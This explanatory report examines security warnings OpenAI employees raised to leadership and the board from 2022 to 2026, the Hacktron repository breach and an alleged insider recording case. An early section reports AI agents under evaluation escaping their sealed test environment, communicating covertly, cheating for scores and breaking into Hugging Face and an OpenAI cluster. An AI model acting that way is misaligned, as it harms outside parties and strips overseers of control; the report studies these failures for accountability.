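# OpenAI employees' security warnings to leadership and the board, and management's response, 2022–2026

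## What does security mean at OpenAI, and who is responsible for it?

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five anonymous people familiar with the matter, who say OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and took those concerns to top leaders and the board of directors. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

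OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019, according to its *Built to benefit everyone*. By July 2026 it had roughly 4,500 employees, according to *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's (2026) chart of the company's organisation. Its main product is access to AI models, which are expensive to train and are then stored as files that someone could copy.

### Security and safety

Security means protecting a company's technology, data, systems and people from theft, spying and intrusion. Safety means preventing harm that the AI models themselves cause, either through misuse or through their own behavior. A spy who copies a well-behaved model breaches the company's security without making the model any less safe. A safety failure can also happen without a break-in, such as when a chatbot explains to a customer how to write a computer virus.

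The distinction is less clear when models act on their own. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. OpenAI trains and evaluates agents in test environments that ought to be sealed off from the outside, but in the summer of 2026 some of the agents got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened. The company was measuring how well several models, chiefly one it did not intend to release, could break into software. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to send requests out through it and to leave one another messages. On 10 July one agent found 14 login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, exposed on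 the public internet. Over the next two days agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers to their test. By 19 July agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Much of this is ordinary intrusion. The package service had previously unknown flaws, credentials were exposed, and a supposedly sealed machine could reach the internet. A human attacker with a foothold in that machine could have used the same route. But nobody had directed these agents to break in, and their conduct is a safety matter. OpenAI traces it to cheating for a better score, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, communication without permission, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. When OpenAI later tested a model with the standing instructions and control software used in ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

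Treating such an event only as a security matter can leave part of the problem unfixed. On 5 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI opened a security incident because heavy agent traffic had knocked out Artifactory. The security team blocked one attack route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents had been using the service to communicate with one another, although an internal team had seen signs of this in late May. By 8 July the agents had internet access again.

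OpenAI now classifies the containment of its own models as security. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published under that heading in October 2026, describes offline settings for training and evaluation.

### What OpenAI has to protect

Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity executive whom ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes, lists what hackers look for at AI companies: research and know-how, the language models themselves, sources of training data, and commercial information. At OpenAI the main assets are these:

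- Model weights, the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves. Whoever copies them, and has suitable chips, can run the model without paying to train it. OpenAI could not monitor that copy, cut off its user or switch it off.
- Source code, the programs that train, test and run the models. A competitor could reuse it. An attacker could also search it for flaws and forgotten passwords, and so prepare a second break-in.
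- Research methods: which ideas worked, at what scale, and which failed. They would save a rival the cost of the experiments, including the failed ones.
- Internal communications. These can give away research and business plans, and they tell a spy who knows what, who is travelling where and whom to approach or impersonate.
- User data, above all the logs of what people type into ChatGPT. A thief could use them for blackmail, for fraud, or for spying on the users' employers. The harm falls on customers first, and a competitor would gain little from it.

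Independent researchers found bugs in 2026 that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other weaknesses that would have exposed source code and ChatGPT logs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. The reported exposures did not include model weights.

Theft of a model's weights is easier to detect than a leaked research idea because the weights are large files. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 350 gigabytes, and sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes nearly eight hours. A company can watch for transfers of that size, limit the speed at which data leaves its network, and keep the files on a few machines. These measures don't make theft impossible, since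 350 gigabytes also fit on a portable drive, but they give defenders a chance to notice it. A research idea may fit in one sentence, which an employee can remember and repeat at dinner or to a new employer without network monitoring detecting anything.

A break-in in early 2023 shows the difference between stealing model weights and stealing the knowledge behind them. The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, according to two people cited in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star's reprint of a 2024 New York Times article. So a company can protect its weights well and still lose much of what makes them valuable. Someone who steals only the weights gets a working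 model but not the knowledge of how to build the next one.

The harm stolen weights could do depends on what the model can do. The Star also reports that in 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Meta was giving its models' designs away at the time. Amodei's judgement fitted the models of 2024, but in August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its models, without sufficient safeguards, could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. A thief would have the weights without the surrounding controls that made the hundredfold difference in OpenAI's test, so a security failure can become a safety problem elsewhere. However, OpenAI also expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and once they do, a thief has less to gain from stealing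 a model of that level.

### Three kinds of attacker

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company defends itself against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Her remarks appear in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report.

An insider already has a badge and a password, so the defences at the edge of the network do not apply. Protection against insiders depends on how much each employee can open and whether anyone notices unusual use. Federal and California law also limit screening by forbidding OpenAI to reject job applicants because of their nationality. In a 2024 interview carried by The Star, Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, defended open hiring but acknowledged that it "comes with some risks".

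Cybercriminals mostly want money, so customer records, passwords and anything that supports a ransom demand are worth more to them than a training method they cannot use. A nation-state may want the technology itself, and it has the patience and staff to spend months on one target. It can also recruit an insider or hire criminals, so the three kinds of threat overlap.

A case from October 2026 shows how insider and foreign threats can overlap. US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested the charges, and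 contact with a royal does not prove that the Saudi state directed anything. If they are true, an insider who may have served foreign interests was targeting conversations, the asset that file controls protect least.

The type of attacker also affects how a company responds. OpenAI did not call in the FBI after the 2023 break-in. The Star reports that executives did not think the break-in endangered national security, since they took the hacker for a private person whom, as far as they knew, no foreign government was supporting. A company would find that hard to verify on its own.

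The agents of July 2026 fit none of Widmann's categories. Like insiders, they started within OpenAI's systems, but no person or government had recruited them.

### Who decides

A board of directors oversees a company's security rather than running it. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, asks questions, and can insist on changes. At OpenAI its powers over security are wider than usual. Since a restructuring in 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit). According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has criticised the restructuring, the Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model, and its board alone appoints the company's directors. Not For Private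 Gain (2026) adds that the directors may not weigh stockholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions. The Foundation board oversees safety and security through its Safety and Security Committee, which the Foundation says "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI".

On paper, then, a director who thought security was too weak could not use the share price as a reason to leave it that way. But the power to stop a release is poorly suited to deciding which engineers may open which folders, which is management's responsibility.

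As chief executive, Sam Altman is ultimately responsible for security at OpenAI. The technology news site The Information reported that in March 2026 he told staff he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres.

Below Altman, the two people who matter most for security are Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, who is responsible for defending the company's systems and data. According to accounts of The New York Times' reporting from September 2026, these two men make most daily security decisions and Altman is little involved. Altman's own announcement in March is consistent with this. The evidence on Brockman is less clear. In July, Palazzolo reported that he answered to Altman and spent most of his time writing code. A month later,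 after a wave of executive departures, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), from the news site Axios, cited a source who said he was getting more involved at every level of the company. Neither report describes his part in a particular security decision.

Safety is managed separately from security. The safety team is part of the research division under Mark Chen, the research chief, who argues that this gives it a say in decisions about models from the start, The Next Web reports. Critics say it makes the team somewhat less independent. An escape like the one in July 2026 involves both safety and security.

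These arrangements are recent. Knight was head of security when the 2023 break-in became public in 2024, and Brockman was on leave from that August until the end of the year, as Fortune (2024) reported. A warning "to management" could therefore have reached different people depending on the year.

This is even more true of "the board". The directors removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days. Only Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, remains from the board that removed him, according to Inside Philanthropy. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had misled the board about safety processes on several occasions and had not told it about ChatGPT's launch, Fortune reported. Her complaint was about safety, but it is also relevant to security because directors rely heavily on management for information.

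By May 2024 the directors included D'Angelo, Bret Taylor, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself, and OpenAI (2024) named all four to the new committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and had long experience defending against foreign spies, joined them in June. After the 2025 restructuring, the Foundation and the company had separate boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both in July 2026. Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the Foundation's board in September. He got a seat on the Foundation board's committee but was only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

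## What did Reuters say employees told leaders and the board?

Reuters published the report on 3 November 2026, three weeks after the Justice Department announced charges against the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. It first cites "a number of former employees" who were not surprised to hear of the device, then describes the older warnings. The report combines three claims that need different evidence: that employees warned their superiors, that the weaknesses they described were real, and that management preferred speed to security.

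The table lists the source for each statement in AsiaOne's version of the Reuters story. The count for security reviews comes from Daniel Walker's summary for Radar Digital, *OpenAI received internal security alerts since before ChatGPT, Reuters reveals* (2026).

| What Reuters reported | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Employees raised security concerns inside OpenAI before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 | Five people familiar with the matter |
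| Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board | The same five |
| Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security | The same five, passing on what those employees thought |
| Employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information with relative ease | The same five |
| Employees could read about projects that had nothing to do with their own work | The same five |
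| Researchers changed internal testing tools without regular security reviews | Three people |
| An executive, Thibault Sottiaux, recently took charge of securing internal systems | Two people |
| Sottiaux moved a quarter of production engineers to security work in August 2026 | One of those two |

These are counts of people who spoke to Reuters. How many employees complained is unknown, and "some staffers" could mean three people or thirty.

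Reuters describes the five sources as familiar with "the matter" and, later, with OpenAI's practices. Neither phrase shows whether they worked in security, or whether they gave or witnessed any of the warnings. Someone who warned a director can describe what they said and how the director answered, but someone who heard about the meeting afterwards can confirm only that colleagues were talking about it.

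The report's history of the warnings comes entirely from the five sources. Its named and written sources concern other things. A court filing supports the account of the recorder, and Will DePue, a former researcher, criticised AI leaders in a public post.

### What the employees warned of

The most serious warning was that a foreign government could learn OpenAI's secrets with relative ease. Reuters names no government that did so. Radar Digital likewise notes that the testimony as a whole does not show that the alleged weaknesses led to any leak.

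The employees based their case largely on how much one employee could see. According to the five, OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository and much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. If that is right, an outsider could learn about many projects by recruiting or impersonating just one well-placed employee.

The recorder prompted the story but is weak evidence for its claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the accused engineer had worked at OpenAI only since July 2025, so his case can't show how good security was before ChatGPT. Prosecutors allege that he used a workplace tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. That fits the complaint that employees could find out too much, although many companies let staff see which rooms are free. Prosecutors also allege that cameras recorded him near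 a room he wasn't authorized to enter.

Other details in the same case favour OpenAI. Its staff found the device on about 30 September, roughly two days after they believe someone plugged it into the back of a television, and the device's contents were encrypted. The engineer is presumed innocent, and nobody has shown that the practices the five describe made the bugging possible. The former employees' lack of surprise is weak evidence that they did, because it reflects how they felt about OpenAI's security in October 2026, after the event, and people tend to believe in hindsight that they expected an event.

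### Who heard the warnings, and when

Reuters gave only one date for the warnings, reporting that employees raised concerns internally before ChatGPT's launch. Reuters then reported, without a date, that they shared their concerns with top leaders and the board. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) combines the two statements and reports that employees went to senior leaders and the board before the launch. That may be what happened, but the Reuters wording would also be true if someone complained to a team leader in 2021 and nobody spoke to a board member until 2024.

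The mention of Anthropic suggests that at least some of the conversations came later. Anthropic did not release its chatbot, Claude, until March 2023, and a conclusion that management was preoccupied with keeping pace with Anthropic fits the years after ChatGPT's release better than the years before. This is weak evidence, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and their old colleagues could have seen it as a rival from the start.

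The dates matter because the standard for good security changed over the period. Reuters notes that AI became a strategic asset for the United States after ChatGPT came out, and the pressure to protect it from foreign rivals grew. Small research companies commonly let every engineer read nearly all the code, but an executive who accepted this in 2025, when OpenAI was a much more attractive target, made a different decision from one who accepted it in early 2022.

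In its account of the warnings, Reuters also does not name the leaders or directors who received them, and neither do the summaries by Radar Digital and EconoTimes. "Top leaders" could mean the chief executive, the head of security or the head of a research group. "The board" is just as vague because its membership has changed so much. Bret Taylor, who chairs the present board, referred to "the prior board" when responding to former director Helen Toner.

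According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner said that Altman's inaccurate accounts of safety processes made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. They might have found an employee's security warning just as hard to check.

Taylor replied that a review had found that the earlier board did not dismiss Altman out of concern about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Employees may still have warned directors about security, and the directors could have raised the warnings with management and accepted the answer.

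The largest gap in the story is the board's response. Reuters does not report how the directors replied, whether they asked for an audit, or whether they raised the matter with Altman. Much of the responsibility would be theirs if they did nothing, whereas it would point to a failure of management if they ordered changes and did not get them.

Reuters also does not quote any emails, memos or meeting minutes when it describes the warnings. Five weeks earlier, The New York Times had described emails in which two employees alerted top executives months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, in a report that The Straits Times reprinted. Emails are better evidence because they have a date, a sender and a recipient, and their wording does not change with hindsight. The Reuters sources were describing events that were in some cases four or more years old, and by the time their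 account appeared, the Hugging Face break-in and the recorder had made earlier warnings look prophetic.

### How well other evidence supports the three claims

The claim that employees gave warnings is the best supported, at least for the period after ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had raised concerns. In a statement reproduced by Cyber Daily, spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated his concerns, but denied that they had led to his departure and disagreed with how he described its security. She added that OpenAI had told its board about the 2023 break-in before he joined. The board therefore heard about at least one security problem, though from the company rather than from a worried employee. None of this evidence covers the period before November 2022, for which the five have no public corroboration.

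OpenAI has partly conceded that the weaknesses were real. It told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and "has restricted" access to sensitive work, which it would have had no reason to do if access had already been narrow. One of the five sources also said that OpenAI had tightened access, but neither the source nor the company said when.

The evidence for 2026 is firmer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own technical review found the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. This is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because OpenAI was admitting its own failures. But the review concerns agents that did not exist in 2022, and it can't confirm what employees were worried about then.

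The claim about management's priorities is the most indirect. An executive said or did something in a meeting, an employee drew a conclusion from it, one of the five reported that conclusion, and Reuters summarised it. Reuters does not report any executive saying that speed came first. The employees may have seen a request for stricter controls fail, which would be evidence for the claim, but the report describes no such request.

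An unsatisfying meeting has other possible explanations. The executives may have thought the risk smaller than the employees did, lacked security engineers, or made changes that the employees never saw. They may also have valued openness for its own sake. EconoTimes notes that Reuters acknowledges that comparatively open research practices help AI companies recruit and encourage creative work, while extra controls take up engineers' time. A manager who kept the code open for those reasons would have put research ahead of security without considering Google.

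Reuters adds that security measures could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. EconoTimes attributes this to Reuters' sources, but in the text on AsiaOne it is Reuters' own, unsourced remark. Those plans may help explain decisions in 2026, but they could hardly explain what executives told employees before ChatGPT was released.

### What OpenAI replied

Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' concerns and their view that management had not acted on them. Spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that OpenAI is among the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. She said the company takes seriously its responsibility to protect its technology, data and people, which she called "a matter of national importance". She also said that OpenAI's recent actions show its security programme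 is working, "identifying risks and responding decisively", and that the company will keep strengthening its defences as technology and threats change.

She answered the charge of neglect only in general terms, and Reuters quotes no budget, staffing figure or date from her. Heavy spending would not refute the employees' conclusion either, since a company can spend a great deal on security and still put product deadlines first whenever the two conflict. The recent actions she referred to are also consistent with both accounts. Finding the recorder within days supports hers, but a company that reassigns a quarter of its engineers to security in August 2026 may be responding decisively to risks that employees had pointed out years before.

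Widmann did not confirm or deny the story's central claim that employees had warned leaders or the board. She also did not say when any warnings came or what response employees received. Her silence is not confirmation, because companies seldom discuss internal conversations and a spokesperson may not know what a director heard in 2022.

OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. This limits the employees' warning but doesn't refute it, because the hacker in 2023 stole design details without reaching the systems that house the models.

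The nearest thing to an official answer about the early period came two years earlier, in 2024, when Matt Knight, then head of security, said that OpenAI had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT", as The Star reported. Knight and the five sources could all be right, since investing in security includes hiring security staff, who are often the people who complain that security is inadequate.

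### How far five unnamed sources can carry the story

Reuters knows who its five anonymous sources are, so it can check that they worked where they claim to have worked and compare their accounts. That makes their accounts far more reliable than a rumour, but how much more depends on whether they learned what they know separately.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five sources has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about whether employees warned the board. If they learned of it independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If they all heard it from the same colleague, the chance is still 30 per cent. Reuters does not say which case is closer to the truth, but people who worked together at a company the size of OpenAI in 2022 probably knew many of the same stories.

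The sources may also share a grievance. Former employees who left in frustration have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who thought security was adequate, and Reuters does not report how many people it approached who disagreed. A shared grievance could easily bias their view of why an executive turned down a request. But it is unlikely to make five people invent a code repository, and OpenAI confirmed that the repository existed when it could easily have denied it.

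Some details make it less likely that Reuters' sources were coordinating an attack on the company. One of the five gave OpenAI credit for restricting access, and two people told Reuters about the new effort to secure its systems. The story's figure of a quarter of engineers also closely matches what OpenAI had announced the day before, though the company called them product engineers rather than production engineers.

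An earlier Reuters story gives a rough idea of how reliable such sources are. Unnamed OpenAI employees told the agency that they had known for weeks about a swarm of the company's agents targeting a German wiki, and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). It denied that company lawyers had pressured anyone, although the employees had accused executives, and did not say when it had learned of the attack. The sources were right about the attack, but their account of management's behavior remained in dispute. One case is limited evidence, but it is a reason to trust the five more on the existence of warnings than on the motives of those who received them.

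Reuters writes that "certain details" of the employees' complaints had not appeared before, but doesn't say which. Much of the surrounding material was already public by 3 November, including the 2023 break-in, Aschenbrenner's concerns, the emails of the two employees, the recorder and DePue's post. The main new details seem to be the claim that the warnings began before ChatGPT and the description of how widely employees could read OpenAI's code. OpenAI has answered the point about the code, but the five people's accounts are still the only evidence for the early date.

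## Could someone have taken OpenAI's technology?

In July 2026 a small security firm called Hacktron started from OpenAI's public community forum and, in under three days, reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. Hacktron says it took nothing, and it reported the flaws. The warning that outsiders could get at OpenAI's technology with relative ease was right about the code, at least that summer. No public evidence shows that anyone could have copied the model weights, and Hacktron's success doesn't show how hard it would have been to reach the code in 2022.

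The people who spoke to Reuters criticised OpenAI for keeping its code in a single repository, storing research documents on GitHub and Slack, and changing its testing tools without regular security reviews. These practices make work faster and many software companies follow them, so they don't prove carelessness on their own. The risk depends on how much an intruder could access with one stolen account.

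### One repository for most of the code

OpenAI's monorepo, the single repository that many of its projects share, was public knowledge long before Reuters wrote about it. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes Calvin French-Owen, who had just left the company after a little over a year, on its "giant monorepo". French-Owen described mostly Python code, with libraries by Google veterans next to throwaway experiments by new PhD graduates. Because he was writing about engineering culture and not complaining about security, his account is good evidence that OpenAI used a monorepo in 2024 and 2025.

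An intruder with one engineer's account could read much of this. GitHub, which hosts the repository, lets a company decide which repositories an account or program may open. But those permissions can't restrict access to individual folders within a repository, as Plumb explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). A company can also require a colleague's approval before anyone merges a change into the shared code. That limits what an intruder can alter, but they can still read projects that the account's owner never worked on.

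Engineers like the arrangement because someone who fixes a shared component can update every project that relies on it in one step, and nobody has to request access to see how a colleague solved a problem. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during French-Owen's time there, and newcomers could learn how its systems worked by reading the code. Splitting the code up means deciding who needs access to what on each project, and then handling exceptions.

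The repository's messiness used to offer some protection. According to AsiaOne, it was dense and complicated enough to have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Suppose it holds ten million lines. A person reading a thousand lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years. A hundred agents, each reading a hundred lines a second, would finish in 17 minutes. They would not understand all of it, but an intruder looking for one training method or forgotten password would not need them to.

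OpenAI might notice an account that opened every file in an evening, but the intruder could copy the code first and search it elsewhere. Ten million lines of code at 40 characters each come to 400 megabytes, which would take about half a minute to send over a 100-megabit connection. The limits on transfer speed that help protect weights therefore do very little to protect code.

Agents give attackers another way in. According to OpenAI, more than 92 per cent of its technical staff used Codex, its coding agent, by December 2025. Such an agent needs to read code to work on it, so whoever takes over an engineer's Codex account may get the repository too. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should first check the agent's credential, the password or digital key it uses, and work out everything the credential gives access to.

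OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories and that the monorepo holds neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. Avakian recommends this kind of separation. He argues that code with different security needs may not belong in the same monorepo, though he doesn't consider monorepos dangerous in themselves. OpenAI's reply is still hard to assess, because "much of" leaves some sensitive work unaccounted for and the company has not listed what it considers critical. A rival might value a training tool that OpenAI regards as routine. Code can also help someone steal the weights, since it may reveal which machines store them and which accounts can open them.

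### Research documents on GitHub and Slack

Slack is a workplace messaging service whose channels keep a searchable record of messages. OpenAI employees use it for nearly all communication and barely use email, according to besthub.dev's *Inside OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of an insider's account. That account is probably French-Owen's essay, since the remarks about the code closely match his, so the summary shouldn't count as a separate source.

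Source code shows an intruder what a company has built, while research notes and chat can show why it built it that way, which experiments failed, and what it plans to try next. The 2023 hacker found design details in staff discussions. An intruder with one employee's Slack account could read any channel that employee could, and might find passwords that people had pasted into chats.

The insider's account also helps explain why OpenAI worked so openly. It describes many small teams working in parallel without a common plan, and researchers choosing directions out of curiosity rather than on orders. In such a lab, a researcher who can't read other teams' notes will repeat their failed experiments. Leaders were also active on Slack and made decisions quickly there. Confining each project to its own members would have slowed the kind of work OpenAI was good at.

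Old chat logs are tedious for an outsider to search by keyword, since projects have code names and useful remarks may appear in conversations about something else. A language model can answer a plain question by combining information from hundreds of messages, and many companies now give employees assistants that do this. These assistants save employees a lot of time, but they can also save time for a spy who has taken over an employee's account.

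OpenAI's answer is that it has restricted access to sensitive work, though the restriction is undated, and Reuters places the heavy use of GitHub and Slack "in the past". But access to documents is easier to restrict than access to conversations. If two researchers discuss a restricted project in a general channel, everyone in that channel can see what they disclose.

### Testing tools that changed without regular reviews

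The complaint about testing tools concerns what an intruder could change as well as what they could read. A testing tool typically starts up a model, gives it tasks and scores the results, so it needs permission to run the model and use powerful computers. It often needs credentials for other services too. An intruder with the account of a researcher who maintained such a tool could see the tests and their results, and might also be able to rewrite the tool to run the intruder's commands with the tool's permissions. Security staff look for this kind of weakness in a security review.

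Researchers skip reviews because much of what they write is temporary. French-Owen said that most ideas at OpenAI begin as small experiments and go into a larger training run only if the results look promising. A two-week review is pointless for a tool that will be used for one week. The danger comes when the experiment succeeds and people keep using a tool that someone wrote in an afternoon, with permissions nobody has checked since.

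Coding agents add to the reviewers' work. OpenAI reported that engineers using Codex merged about 70 per cent more changes. If the same number of reviewers worked the same hours, each change would get about 40 per cent less of their time. Codex makes up for some of this, because by December 2025 it was reviewing every pull request (a proposed code change) within the company. But reviewing each change separately can miss their combined effect, since a hundred edits can each look harmless and still leave a tool with far more access than it needs.

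The models under test have also become a threat to the tools that test them. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in an internal package service. This threat makes the criticism much more serious than it would have been in 2022, when a badly written testing tool mostly helped a human intruder who was already inside. But the flaws were previously unknown, and a routine review might well have missed them, so the attack does not show that missing reviews caused the escape.

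OpenAI replied that it now reviews these tools regularly, but did not say who carries out the reviews or whether those reviewers can delay a test when a release is due.

### How Hacktron reached the monorepo

Hacktron's break-in is the best test of the employees' complaint about the monorepo, because the firm did what they had warned an outsider could do. Its researchers began with OpenAI's community forum, which ran on another company's software and let members sign in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Plumb, they used a flaw in that software to take control of the forum on 25 July 2026. A separate mistake in OpenAI's login setup then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. One of those people was an OpenAI employee whose Codex account was connected to the company's code on GitHub. The employee did not have to click on anything or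 make any further mistake.

The researchers opened one harmless pull request in the monorepo to prove they had access, then stopped. They did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that the team had access to the internal repository before it told OpenAI about the flaws. This is true but easy to misread as saying that the team stole code.

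The researchers could probably have read it, since an account that can propose changes to a private repository can normally read that repository too. GitHub's permissions would not have confined them to one folder. They wrote that what they could theoretically have accessed "was huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails", because people connect all these services to Codex and ChatGPT. Their actual access through this account depended on which services its owner had connected, and the researchers didn't look.

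Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers had trouble making the attack on the forum software reliable with Opus 4.8, then switched to Opus 5, which had just come out. Working on its own, Opus 5 broke into a practice copy of the software in four hours. Reuters' sources worried about what AI could find once an intruder was inside, but here it also sped up the break-in. If a small firm could do this in a few days with a commercial model, a state-backed attacker presumably could have too.

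About 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem. A post titled "The OpenAI Developer Community Forum is back!" appeared on OpenAI's forum on 27 July, which suggests that the company had taken the forum offline, though the title gives no reason. OpenAI did not respond to Plumb's request for comment.

OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, but on 25 July 2026, the day of the break-in, one employee's coding agent could still reach the monorepo. The failure was that someone who controlled a public discussion forum could use it to gain that access. Employee access is not a failure in itself, since many employees need the repository for their jobs. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst interviewed by Plumb, called the incident "something of a warning shot" for the whole industry and said that a repository many people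 can read in full is an attractive target.

Hacktron's work does not disprove OpenAI's main defence, because the researchers did not try to reach the separate repositories or the weights. It also cannot rule out that someone less scrupulous had used the same route earlier. OpenAI could check its login records for signs of this, if it kept them long enough.

### Reports that OpenAI at first disregarded

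Hacktron got a fix within a day. But the researchers who found the flaws affecting staff messages, source code and ChatGPT logs told The New York Times that OpenAI initially disregarded them when they made contact, according to Business Standard.

The researchers said that they viewed the staff messages, but only that they could have seen the code and the chat logs. The messages are therefore the strongest evidence for the employees' complaint about research discussions on Slack. However, the researchers did not describe what the messages said, and internal communications could include everyday chat as well as discussions of training methods.

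The New York Times article came out eleven days after The Express Tribune's report on Hacktron, and some of the researchers in the Times article may have been from Hacktron. If so, the two reports describe some of the same flaws, which should be counted only once. OpenAI's 14-hour repair doesn't fit well with complaints that it ignored people who contacted it, so at least some of those complaints probably concern other flaws.

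OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report, according to a summary in The Straits Times. Its record with Hacktron supports that in one case. A slow first response may also be innocent, since large companies have to sort through many worthless bug reports. But if the company dismisses a real flaw at first, the flaw stays open until it changes its mind, and an outsider who has described it in detail has already shown that other people can find it.

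### The recorder in the conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer whose arrest prompted the Reuters story, was an insider with his own account, so his case tests something different from Hacktron's. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026 on a charge of installing the recorder, which was hidden in toilet paper. The charge has not yet been tried.

The Justice Department set out its fullest case so far in a motion of 25 November, described in Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Prosecutors wrote that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, dating up to September 2026. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content.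 Prosecutors believe he recorded many meetings that he did not attend and had no authority to attend.

These allegations weaken a point in OpenAI's favour, that it apparently discovered the recorder within about two days. Two days is very little time to record dozens of meetings, so if the prosecutors are right, he had probably been recording for longer without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

News reports also differ on what the surveillance video shows. Focal News reports that the footage, from 5 October, shows him planting the device. A Reuters caption reproduced by AsiaOne describes him looking behind a television where a recorder "had been placed". Reuters' version fits the timeline better, because the device was discovered on 30 September and OpenAI's staff already knew about it by 5 October.

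The alleged use of an internal AI tool is most relevant to the employees' warnings. AsiaOne describes a court filing alleging that Alfozan used the tool to look up who was likely to meet Saudi ministers and to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If this is true, he didn't have to break into anything or know where the documents were. That is what employees meant when they complained that staff could find out about matters unrelated to their work. However, the information was about travel and meetings, not code or research.

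Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors believe Alfozan and the Saudi royal exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. They also allege that he had contact with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry. A Saudi engineer at a leading AI company would be an obvious recruit for a Saudi AI project, so the messages are consistent with an ordinary job offer as well as with spying. Neither Focal News nor Bot Mutiny reports an allegation that anyone in Saudi Arabia received a recording.

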